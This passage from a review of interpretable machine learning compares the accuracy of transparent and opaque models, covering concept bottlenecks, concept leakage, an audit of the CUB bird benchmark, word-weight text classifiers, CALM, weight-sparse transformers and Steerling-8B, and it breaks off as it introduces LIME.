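| ProtoPNet | Birds | 84.2 | 79.2 | 5.0 | Carretero and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet | Pets | 91.0 | 80.9 | 10.1 | Carretero and colleagues |
| OPAL | Birds | 84.2 | 85.6 | −1.4 | Carretero and colleagues |
| OPAL | Pets | 91.0 | 92.8 | −1.8 | Carretero and colleagues |
| CHiQPM | Birds | 86.6 | 85.3 | 1.3 | Norrenbrock and colleagues |
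| CHiQPM | Cars | 92.1 | 91.9 | 0.2 | Norrenbrock and colleagues |
| CHiQPM | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.1 | 75.3 | 0.8 | Norrenbrock and colleagues |
| Concept bottleneck (ResNet-50) | ImageNet, 100 classes | 91.3 | 85.5 | 5.8 | Tapli and colleagues |
| Concept bottleneck (ResNet-50) | Places | 47.3 | 35.4 | 11.9 | Tapli and colleagues |
| Concept bottleneck (Perception Encoder) | ImageNet, 100 classes | 96.6 | 96.1 | 0.4 | Tapli and colleagues |
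| Concept bottleneck (CLIP) | Actions | 44.1 | 41.5 | 2.6 | Tong and colleagues |

The older prototype designs were usually less accurate than an opaque network. Carretero and colleagues compared eight of these designs with the same opaque network on five data sets. The designs scored below the network in 30 of the 40 cases, including every case on dog breeds and flowers. OPAL scored above it on all five data sets. Carretero and colleagues also tried OPAL with nine different networks, where it matched or beat the opaque version in 39 of 45 settings and lost at most one percentage point in the others.

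Part of that success probably comes from weak opaque baselines. The opaque ResNet-50 in the OPAL experiments, a standard network from 2016, scored 72.6 percent on birds, while Norrenbrock and colleagues got 86.6 percent from the same type of network on the same photographs. OPAL raised the ResNet-50 score to 80.8 percent, which is 8.2 points above its own baseline but 5.8 points below theirs. In the OPAL experiments, the smallest of three ConvNeXt networks also beat both larger versions on birds and cars, which suggests that the larger ones could have done better with different training. OPAL may still have a real advantage when photographs are scarce, because fixing the output channels in advance restricts the model, which can lower the estimation error. The bird collection has only about 59 photographs per species, including those held back for testing.

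CHiQPM is more convincing because its opaque baseline is much stronger. It loses between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points of accuracy against that baseline. Retraining the features seems to improve accuracy a great deal. On ImageNet, glm-saga, an earlier method for making the final layer sparse, scored 58.0 percent, while two later methods that chose features with glm-saga and then retrained them scored 72.7 and 74.3 percent.

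When a prediction is uncertain, a model can return a set of candidates instead of a single guess. CHiQPM needs larger sets than a standard method to include the right species equally often, a disadvantage that comparing first guesses does not show. It builds each set from classes that share its most active features, so if a photograph does not show the eye clearly, the set may contain several species of black bird. To include the right species 88 percent of the time, CHiQPM needs 1.22 species per set on average, compared with 1.16 for the standard method, which builds its sets without a readable rule. To reach 95 percent, it needs 9.05 species, compared with 2.41.

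ResNet-50 is also far from the current frontier. Tapli and colleagues reached 81.6 percent on the full ImageNet with a concept bottleneck, and they cite 84.0 percent for an earlier one called LaBo. Both beat the opaque ResNet-50's 76.1 percent, so a comparison with ResNet-50 doesn't show how much accuracy the best opaque models would gain. The 100-class version of ImageNet allows a closer comparison. Their strongest encoder there, the Perception Encoder, scored 96.6 percent with an opaque classifier and 96.1 percent with a bottleneck. With ResNet-50 as the encoder, the gap was 5.8 points when one vision-language model scored the concepts and 1.2 points with another. Much of the gap can therefore come from how well a system scores its concepts rather than from the bottleneck itself.

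Rudin's claim that vision models can gain some interpretability without losing accuracy holds up fairly well. The best recent designs lose at most one or two points of accuracy on several benchmarks, although the loss on photographs of places was still about twelve points. Whether these results settle the trade-off for images depends on how much of each decision a person can see.

### Reading the explanation

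The last step of a prototype network adds up a few similarity scores, but a deep network has learned how to compute those scores. Norrenbrock and colleagues note that people often cannot predict which image patches such a network will treat as similar. Two wings may match because of their colour, their texture or something no person would notice.

The marked patches can also mislead. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that in an ordinary deep network, the numbers for one location can depend on most or all of the image. OPAL's boxes show where each channel responded most strongly, but pixels outside the box may have contributed to that response. BagNet avoids this problem because its network uses only the pixels in a patch to compute the response for that patch.

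Concept bottlenecks avoid marked patches, but their explanations can be too long to read. Tong and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "frying", for which 332 concepts made a non-zero contribution. The largest contributions, including "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven", made sense, and the full sum gave the right label. When the researchers kept only the top 25 contributions, the model answered "cooking", with "frying" in second place. The other 307 contributions were each small, but together they were about as large as the top eight. A computer can check the full sum, but a person who reads only the first 25 terms will see good reasons for "cooking", which is not the answer the full model gave.

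Shortening the list of contributions lowers accuracy. When Tong and colleagues used a penalty like the lasso to cut the average number of contributions to 31, accuracy fell to about 12 percent. Keeping the 30 highest concept scores in each image instead gave 37.5 percent, still 6.6 points below the opaque classifier. The smaller gap of 2.6 points in the table is for a model whose explanations run to hundreds of terms.

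### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information that has nothing to do with the concept's name. Suppose a model gives "red wing" a score of 0.71 for every cardinal and 0.74 for every tanager. A person would read both as "probably yes", but the label step can use the second decimal to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the label by the inequality

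$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's internal version of concept $i$, $C_i$ is the true value of that concept, and $Y$ is the label. The function $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Leakage occurs when the model's "red wing" score says more about the species than the presence of a red wing does.

Tapli and colleagues found that several popular designs compute the concept scores as $W_c h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the encoder's output, and the label scores as $W_f W_c h(x)$. The product $W_f W_c$ is a single matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the encoder's output. With enough concepts, which ones are used hardly affects accuracy. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law, and accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet was still above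 85 percent.

Adding a non-linear step before the concept scores fixed the algebraic problem. Replacing the concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts had begun to matter. But the model still labelled roughly 60 percent of the images correctly with these meaningless concepts, compared with 1 percent for guessing, so plenty of information must still have leaked through.

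Removing suspicious concepts does not necessarily help either. Tong and colleagues wanted their action classifier to rely less on gender, so they deleted the concepts most closely associated with gender and retrained the model. Its gender bias did not decrease. They suspect the model picked up the same information from the remaining concepts.

### The CUB audit

Most research on concept bottlenecks uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one crowdworker recorded which of 312 attributes were present. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 attributes and replaced the individual answers with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. A cardinal facing away from the camera therefore gets the same beak labels as one in profile.

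In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues asked how much of the accuracy on this benchmark comes from the concepts. The species lists match crowdworkers' answers for individual photographs on only about 82 percent of concepts. A model that reported exactly what the crowdworkers saw would therefore score about 82 percent on concept accuracy, but standard bottlenecks score about 95 percent. The extra accuracy must come from recognizing the species and filling in its usual features.

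Next they trained three types of classifier to name the species in each photograph from its true concept labels alone. The best was right only 37.5 percent of the time, while standard concept bottlenecks score more than 70 percent. Saralajew and colleagues do not treat 37.5 percent as a strict upper limit, since the crowdworkers made mistakes and yes-or-no labels omit gradations visible in the photographs. Even so, the named concepts seem to account for only about half of the usual accuracy.

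To find the source of the rest, they took concept scores from several networks and trained a simple linear classifier to recover the species from those scores alone. They varied how much of the image each score could depend on:

| Image area behind each score | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8 | 72 |
| 33 × 33 pixels (BagNet) | 90.4 | 43 |
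| 17 × 17 pixels (BagNet) | 84.0 | 32 |
| 9 × 9 pixels (BagNet) | 76.2 | 16 |

Restricting each score to a 33-pixel patch reduced the species accuracy recoverable from the scores from 72 to 43 percent, close to what the true concept labels support. Most of the lost accuracy had apparently come from the rest of the bird or its surroundings. Some of it may have been legitimate, because a small patch can miss a wing's shape or pattern. Changing the network may also have altered more than the patch size. Training the patch model on species as well as concepts raised the recoverable accuracy to 55 percent, but concept accuracy fell to 70.6 percent.

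Even scores for individual patches often came from the wrong part of the bird. In models trained on the species lists, the highest-scoring patch was near the head 80 percent of the time for head concepts, but near the body only 18 percent of the time for body concepts. The models often inferred features of the body, wings and tail from the head, which is the easiest part to use for telling species apart. Training on the labels for individual photographs made this less common.

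Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the relevant body part and measured the change in the concept score. In a concept embedding model, which passes a longer list of numbers for each concept, the score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted species still changed in 19.4 percent of cases, and a user could not have told why from the concept scores.

Rounding every concept score to yes or no does not prevent leakage. CUB has 112 concepts, and eight yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of its 200 species a unique code. A network that recognizes the species by any means can output the matching list of concepts, and the label step can look up the species from that list. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports 72.4 percent accuracy on CUB with yes-or-no concepts and no leakage. But the model's concept accuracy was 96.1 percent, far above the 82 percent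 it would score against the species lists if it correctly reported what each photograph shows. If Park used those lists, as the high score suggests, this model was probably inferring some concepts from the species too.

### The case for some leakage

Some designers send extra information around the concepts on purpose. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe such models with one formula:

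$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,\,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, z)$$

Here $c$ stands for the concepts and $z$ for an unnamed side channel. A side channel can close the accuracy gap for any set of concepts, because the prediction can be made from $z$ alone. To measure how much a model depends on its side channel, Debot and Marra replaced $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution that is the same for every image and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on their side channels.

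A side channel can also make up for a final step that is too simple. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts fully determine the label, but no linear step can compute it, for the same reason that a word-count model fails on "not good" and "not bad". A model with a linear final step will use the side channel even though no concept is missing.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model that must identify reptiles without the concept "scales" can either get more information from the image or make more mistakes. On CUB with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck with very little leakage scored 47.6 percent, while one with 500 extra unnamed values scored 73.3 percent.

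He calls leakage benign if the extra values supply what the concepts leave out and each concept's own information stays in a known place, where a person can correct it. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that penalizes wrong labels when the model receives the true concept values. After this training, correcting the leaky model's concepts improved its accuracy. On average, the leaky model also shared 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species with the model with little leakage, nearly as many as the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the less leaky model.

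This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence of how much of a decision they explain. The frying example shows that the largest terms are not enough to explain a decision, because hundreds of small ones can change the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any concept model with an incomplete list gives only a partial explanation, so one might as well choose the accurate one. That is true if the aim is to explain what makes a bird a cardinal. But a model without leakage is better for explaining the model's own decision, because its concept scores fully determine its answer, even when the answer is wrong.

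In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) used drawings of fictional robots to test how incomplete concept lists affect accuracy. They sorted the robots into two types by a rule they made up. An opaque network reached 88 percent accuracy. A concept bottleneck with the right concepts scored 84.5 percent on its own and 92.0 percent after the researchers corrected all its concept scores. When the list left out some foot shapes, the corrected model reached only 85.7 percent. Three designs that let extra information bypass the concepts also failed to beat the opaque network.

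Leakage was most harmful when a vision-language model labelled the concepts for training. In that case, correcting all the bottleneck's concepts reduced its accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 percent. Rounding its own concept scores to yes or no reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The rounding didn't change which concepts the model assigned to each robot, but it removed the decimals the model had been relying on. The concept embedding model, which is trained with corrected concepts, lost almost no accuracy, and it gained 1.8 points from corrections on the list with missing foot shapes. This fits Espinosa Zarlenga's view that the training method determines whether leakage is harmful.

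A concept bottleneck can do much better than an opaque network when people can write down a complete list of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained models to check pictures of completed Sudoku boards, using a dataset of only 1,000 boards. The bottleneck used one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The models could pass uncertain boards to a person but had to be right on 99 percent of the boards they decided themselves. The bottleneck decided about 80 percent of the boards, and the opaque network decided 2.6 percent. The researchers think the opaque network struggled because it had to learn the whole rule at once, while the bottleneck could learn to check each row, column and block separately.

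## How much accuracy do transparent text models lose?

An image model needs a deep network to turn pixels into something a person can name, but text already consists of words, so a text classifier can be transparent from input to output. The loss in accuracy depends mostly on the task. In recent comparisons, transparent classifiers were less accurate than opaque ones by about four or five percentage points when sorting documents by topic and about ten when judging sentiment.

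### Word weights and transformers

The usual transparent model works like the film-review classifier described earlier, except that it has a weight for every word and often for every pair or triple of neighbouring words. Most studies use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a document and scales down the counts of words that appear in many documents. Logistic regression or Naive Bayes then sets the model's weights. Naive Bayes sets each weight separately, based on how often the word occurs under each label.

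These models can be large. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) used 20,000 words and phrases to predict a software bug's severity from a written report. Nobody would read all 20,000 weights, but each prediction uses only the weights for words and phrases in that report. A typical report has about 400 characters, so its full list of contributions would fit on a page or two.

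The opaque alternatives are transformers, neural networks that represent each word as numbers and update those numbers using the surrounding words. Developers first train them on large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers can then fine-tune a transformer by training it further on labelled examples, or prompt it with a description of the labels and at most a few examples. BERT is an older, fairly small transformer that researchers usually fine-tune.

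*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on three standard data sets. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) compares word-count models with fine-tuned BERT on four others. The table gives the percentage test accuracy of the best linear word model and the best opaque model in each comparison.

| Task | Linear | Opaque | Gap | Source |
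|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of software bugs | 49.1 | 52.7 | 3.6 | Kanatov and colleagues |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.1 | 93.3 | 4.2 | Sada and colleagues |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.2 | 93.6 | 4.4 | Singh and colleagues |
| Discussion topics (20 Newsgroups) | 71.2 | 76.3 | 5.1 | Sada and colleagues |
| Sentiment of film-review phrases (SST-2) | 83.4 | 92.4 | 9.0 | Singh and colleagues |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 88.7 | 98.0 | 9.3 | Sada and colleagues |
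| Sentiment of film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.9 | 87.5 | 11.6 | Singh and colleagues |
| Sentiment of financial news | 85.0 | 98.0 | 13.0 | Singh and colleagues |

Sada and colleagues tested their language models on only 500 texts per data set, so the gaps in those rows could be off by a few points. Even so, each of the four sentiment tasks has a larger gap than any of the other four tasks.

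This is nearly the opposite of what the argument about noise predicts, since sentiment labels seemed likely to be ambiguous. But if a model gets 98 percent of Amazon reviews right, very few of the labels can be random, so this task is not noisy by Rudin's definition. Sentiment is hard to classify by weighting individual words because of phrases like "not good", whereas a word like "goalkeeper" suggests a sports story almost regardless of the words around it. Singh and colleagues give a similar reason for the small gap on tweets, where the emotion seems to depend less on combinations of words.

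The bug reports have noisy labels, which may explain much of why the gap there is small. Reporters choose the severity themselves, and Kanatov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about half of duplicate reports, which describe the same problem, have different severities. If 30 percent of the labels were random errors spread evenly over the other three levels, a true gap of 6 points would appear as 3.6 points. Repeated reports also helped the linear model. Eight percent of the test reports had the same text as a training report, and removing them widened the gap in F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases, from 3.7 to 5.0 points.

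The 20 Newsgroups labels are noisy too, because people posted the same message to several groups, but the 5.1-point gap is no smaller than the gap on AG News, which has cleaner labels. The gap is similar for harmful content, where labels may also be noisy. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish text, reports a validation score of 86.8 for logistic regression and 91.1 for a fine-tuned transformer. On text from a different source, the scores fell to 46.2 and 49.6. Some of the logistic regression features were fragments of three to five characters, which are harder to read than words.

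Sada and colleagues view Naive Bayes much more favourably and recommend it whenever labelled data exist, partly because it is over a thousand times faster than a fine-tuned language model. They also point out that on AG News it matched a prompted model with 27 billion parameters and beat one with 397 billion. But Naive Bayes was trained on 10,000 labelled articles, while the prompted models were given at most five. A language model with only 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on labelled articles, beat Naive Bayes by four points.

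Their test on financial posts has the same weakness. They suspected that the Amazon reviews were in the language models' training data, so they tried less familiar posts labelled bullish, bearish or neutral. Naive Bayes scored 81.7 percent and the prompted model 73.0 percent, but the prompted model may only have lacked information about where the annotators drew the line between "neutral" and "bullish". They report no fine-tuned model for these posts, and on the financial news in the table, fine-tuned BERT scored 13 points higher than word counts.

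Prompted models sometimes outperform fine-tuned ones. In Valdes Gonzalez (2026), *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt had an F1 score of 96.5 on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, compared with 94.8 for the best fine-tuned model. On AG News, the best fine-tuned model scored 94.6 and the best prompted one 91.4. A fair estimate of the accuracy gap between transparent and opaque models therefore has to include both kinds of opaque model.

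Simple models don't reliably do better when labelled examples are scarce either, although the statistical argument for restricted model classes suggests they should. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, overtook Naive Bayes after roughly 250 labelled examples on Amazon reviews and AG News, because it had already learned so much from unlabelled text. On 20 Newsgroups, it never caught up, even with all 11,314 training messages. Linear models do sometimes win. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier study in which logistic regression beat several models of the BERT family, but adds that such models get worse with few examples or rare labels.

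### Letting a language model build the features

A language model can also help build a transparent classifier that then makes decisions without it. Singh and colleagues designed one such method, Aug-GAM, to deal with rare phrases. In the training set of their financial news data, 91 percent of three-word phrases occur only once, too rarely to learn a separate weight for each.

Aug-GAM uses BERT to turn each phrase $p$, on its own, into a list of numbers $\phi(p)$. Training then finds one list of weights $w$ that all phrases share, and the score of a text is

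$$s(x) = b + \sum_{p \in x} w \cdot \phi(p).$$

The product $w \cdot \phi(p)$ is a single number that stays the same wherever the phrase appears. One can compute it for every phrase in advance and store the results in a dictionary, after which BERT is no longer needed. "Not luminous" can now get a sensible negative weight even if no training review contains it, because BERT represents it much like other negated compliments.

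This reduced the gap to fine-tuned BERT from 13.0 to 5.2 points on financial news, from 11.6 to 5.9 on Rotten Tomatoes and from 9.0 to 5.5 on SST-2. On the tweets, it fell only from 4.4 to 4.1. Singh and colleagues also tried using Aug-GAM for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest. Accuracy was about half a point lower than with BERT alone, so most of the gap between the two models came from texts on which Aug-GAM was less confident.

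Their other method, Aug-Tree, improves the questions in a decision tree. If the tree-building algorithm splits reviews by whether they contain "not good", GPT-3 generates a hundred similar phrases, and the algorithm keeps those that don't make the split worse. The question might then be whether a review contains any of "bad", "poor" or "dull". The trees were easier to store but less accurate than Aug-GAM.

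*LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea. A Tsetlin machine is a set of rules, such as "contains 'parliament' and 'election'", that vote for or against each label. GPT-4o generated reasons for each label, such as "positive due to plot", and wrote 200 sample texts for each reason. One Tsetlin machine learned from these samples which words go with which reason. A second learned to classify real texts to which the related words had been added.

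On five of six data sets, the rules came within 1.7 points of BERT or slightly beat it, but on SST-2 they were 8.8 points behind. However, Gao, Yadav and colleagues took the BERT and word-count scores from earlier publications. Their word-count score for SST-2, 75.5 percent, is almost 8 points below what Singh and colleagues measured, so it exaggerates how much the rules gain over word counts. BERT is also no longer the strongest baseline. On IMDB, the rules scored 92.1 percent, 1.4 points below BERT but 4.4 below Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Valdes Gonzalez's tests.

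The added words also make the rules less trustworthy than they look. For the review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending", the method adds "engaging" and "writing", so a rule can depend on words that the reviewer never used. For the medical text "There was no evidence of immunosuppression", it adds "immune" and "suppression", and a rule containing both words then tags the text as about immune evasion. The paper counts this as a successful correction because it matches the recorded label, even though the sentence reports a negative finding. However, anyone who reads the rule can see the mistake.

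In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) classify texts using yes-or-no features instead of words. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten features, such as whether a text "contains sports-specific terminology", and answers all ten for each text. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each answer. After each round, Haiku receives the classifier's mistakes, how often each feature applies under each label, and how much accuracy changes when that feature is removed. It keeps the useful features and replaces the others. In a task on emotions in online comments, it replaced "presence of exclamation marks", which fits several emotions, with a feature for concrete threats, which points to anger.

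| Data set | TF-IDF | Ten evolved features | Prompted Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.0 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotions in online comments | 31.3 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk | 62.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

These test accuracies come from samples of only 500 texts, 400 of them for training, and the study includes no fine-tuned model. The researchers also wrote the credit texts from a table, and prompted Haiku did little better than guessing on them because it called 77 to 85 percent of applicants "at risk". With the 10,000 articles that Sada and colleagues used, plain word weights reached 89.1 percent on AG News, so the ten features mainly improve accuracy when labels are scarce.

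These methods are opaque in different ways. Aug-GAM's dictionary is complete before the first prediction, so a reader can follow everything except why BERT led to a particular weight. Any weight produced by a training algorithm has the same limitation. In the evolved-feature classifier, a language model, Haiku, answers the questions again for every text. A reader can see that "concrete threat" counted towards anger and can check whether the comment contains one, but can't see how Haiku reached its answer. Butler and colleagues note that Haiku's errors carry over into the classifier.

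The answers might leak information too, as concept scores do in image models. Haiku receives the whole text and all ten questions together, so it could recognize a sports story and then answer yes to any question about sport. But it isn't trained to improve the classifier's accuracy, so its answers are less likely to carry extra information than the concept scores of a model that learns concepts and labels together.

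### One score for each section of a medical note

CALM keeps a large language model in every decision but limits how its outputs combine. Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, designed it for documents that already have parts, such as the "chief complaint" and "medical history" sections of a hospital admission note. An ordinary fine-tuned model reads the whole note at once. CALM reads each of its $M$ sections separately and averages their scores:

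$$z = b + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i(x_i)$$

The score $\ell_i$ depends only on section $x_i$. If the medical history raises a patient's predicted risk of death, a doctor can read off exactly by how much, and the other sections cannot affect that number.

Few of the patients died, so accuracy would be a poor measure here. Karthikeyan K and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve instead. Precision is the share of flagged patients who died, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flagged. The area summarizes precision over all levels of recall, and 1 is a perfect score. Random guessing would score about 0.10 on the admission notes, where 1,020 of 9,773 test patients died. The researchers built CALM on up to seven language models, and these are the averages:

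| Input | Parts per patient | Ordinary model | CALM | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission notes | 8 | 0.505 | 0.473 | 0.032 |
| Questions and answers | 50 | 0.456 | 0.437 | 0.019 |
| Discharge notes | 22 | 0.256 | 0.264 | −0.008 |

The difference on discharge notes is too small to mean much, as only 261 patients in that test set died. The other two losses are modest, but they don't include all the accuracy lost. Another language model had converted the same admission notes into the 50 questions and answers to make the parts shorter and more specific, and that conversion alone lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.049. Going from an ordinary model on the full notes to CALM on the 50 answers therefore lowers the score by about 0.07. A doctor who wants a score for each specific fact loses roughly twice as much accuracy as one who is satisfied with a score for each section.

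CALM also misses interactions between facts in different sections. For example, a laboratory result may be harmless in a young patient but worrying in an old one. An extension called CALM² adds a score for every pair of sections, which a person can still inspect as a chart. On the admission notes, CALM² performed better than CALM with some language models and settings and worse with others. It matched the ordinary model only when both used the smallest language model.

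Within a section, CALM is as opaque as any other language model. "Medical history: +1.2" gives the section's exact contribution to the calculation, but a medical history can run to many sentences, and the network that produced the 1.2 may have 8 billion parameters. The doctor knows which section to look at but has to guess what in it led to the score.

### Language models with few connections

Generating text is much harder than choosing among a handful of labels. Researchers usually compare text-generating models by their loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey designs meant to make these models readable without a separate explanation method. They call a design intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the path to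 the output, so that changing them changes what the model produces. Designs that meet this definition vary widely in how transparent they are, as two recent projects show.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the computation itself in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary, dense transformer, each unit connects to thousands of others. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

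To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm removed as many units as it could by fixing them at their average values, while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The remaining units form a circuit, and the fewer connections it has, the easier it should be to understand. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

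The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. Near the start of the network, one unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the network writes. The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the network, and performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

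Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The researchers tested this, and the model failed as they had predicted. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A list of important words would probably not reveal this weakness, because the problem lies in how the model combines them.

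Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the capability of frontier models. Comparing models at equal loss doesn't show this inefficiency, because a dense model needs far less computation to reach the same loss. At a given model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

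OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these models' computation remain uninterpreted. Explaining each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had picked circuits that looked simple.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI company, used a less resource-intensive approach for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* as a fairly standard transformer with a layer of concepts inserted just before the output. To train it, they built a system that labelled over a trillion words and word fragments with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent" or "Mediterranean cuisine".

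The transformer summarizes the text so far as a list of numbers $h$. The concept layer rewrites this list as the sum of three parts: $k$ from the named concepts, $u$ from concepts that the model discovered for itself, and a leftover $\varepsilon$. The score for a possible next word $y$ is then

$$h \cdot W_y = k \cdot W_y + u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is that word's list of output weights. Since $k$ is itself a sum over concepts, one can calculate exactly how much "Mediterranean cuisine" added to the score for "olive". One can also turn the concept up or down and see the text change.

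To measure the concept layer's effect on accuracy, the team trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. In Guide Labs' shorter account with the same title (2026), the two curves of loss against computing power run parallel, with a small gap between them. The technical report instead describes a small, fixed shift in the scaling exponents. If these exponents govern how fast the loss falls, the distinction matters. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is computing power. If the concept layer lowered $\alpha$ by 0.01, that part of the loss would grow by about 7 percent relative to the opaque model's over a thousandfold increase in $C$, and by 15 percent over a millionfold increase. In the team's experiments, such a small difference would be hard to distinguish from a constant gap.

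They also predicted Steerling-8B's loss from much smaller models and came within 0.11 nats, so the model's typical probability for the right word was within about 10 percent of the forecast. The forecast is useful for planning a training run but may be too imprecise to confirm that a small gap stays constant at 8 billion parameters.

On seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged 57.8. Guide Labs puts the shortfall at about 10 percent. Of the three models trained with about twice Steerling's computing power, two scored lower, at 48.2 and 49.3, but LLaDA 8B scored 61.8. Steerling's lead over the two lower-scoring models comes mainly from school mathematics problems, on which it scored 44.4 to their 13.1 and 17.4. On the five benchmarks without mathematics,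 it was about two points behind both. Steerling's training included an extra stage with more code and mathematics, so these scores reflect differences in training data as well as the accuracy lost by using concepts, and the paired training runs are better evidence of that loss.

The accuracy loss may be small partly because the layer's leftover term can carry anything the concepts miss, much like the side channels that close the accuracy gap in image models. Gao, Meng and colleagues classify designs with side channels as intrinsically interpretable but say these designs lose some fidelity in exchange for capability. Madsen and colleagues report that in larger models, a greater share of each prediction goes through the concepts rather than the leftover term. That is encouraging, although the model discovered some of those concepts itself, and a person still has to interpret them.

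The model's named concepts affect its decisions because they enter the sum that sets each word's score. A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* therefore goes too far in suggesting that training concepts to match human labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. But the score for the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" might also respond to something else that often appears in recipes, and the sum would still give each word's score exactly.

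The two teams therefore measure different things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues count the connections a model needs to do a task, and reducing that number throughout the network greatly reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues measure how accurately the model detects concepts, how well it separates them, how closely they match their labels and how much of the output they account for. A model can do well on all of these measures without a simpler transformer underneath, and Guide Labs itself describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model". A reader can see that the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" made "olive" more likely, but the model still gets from the prompt to that concept through an ordinary deep network.

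## How does a local method explain one decision of an opaque model?

One way to avoid the accuracy gap is to keep the opaque model and explain its decisions one at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made an influential case for this approach in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*.

They argue that if a separate program produces the explanation, developers can use whichever model is most accurate, and explaining it doesn't change its predictions. They also argue that an explanation only has to hold near the one input someone is asking about, even though no simple account fits the whole of a complicated model. In the same way, a street map can treat the ground as flat even though the Earth is round. They write that it is easy to explain why a model labels "This is not bad" as positive, even if nobody can explain the complete model.

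They doubted that a readable model of sentiment could be accurate, and among text tasks, the measured accuracy gaps between readable and opaque models are indeed largest for sentiment. They also saw practical advantages in keeping the explanation separate from the model. The explanation can use words even if the model computes with embeddings, and a team can replace its model without teaching users to read a new kind of explanation.

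Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that a flexible model's local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, because the model can use the same word differently in different texts. They also conceded that some laws may require an exact explanation, and that a transparent model may be preferable if it is just as accurate with a few well-chosen features. The first part of their argument is hard to dispute, but the second depends on how well a simple explanation fits the model near the input.

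### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which gives the full procedure. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software applies LIME to text.

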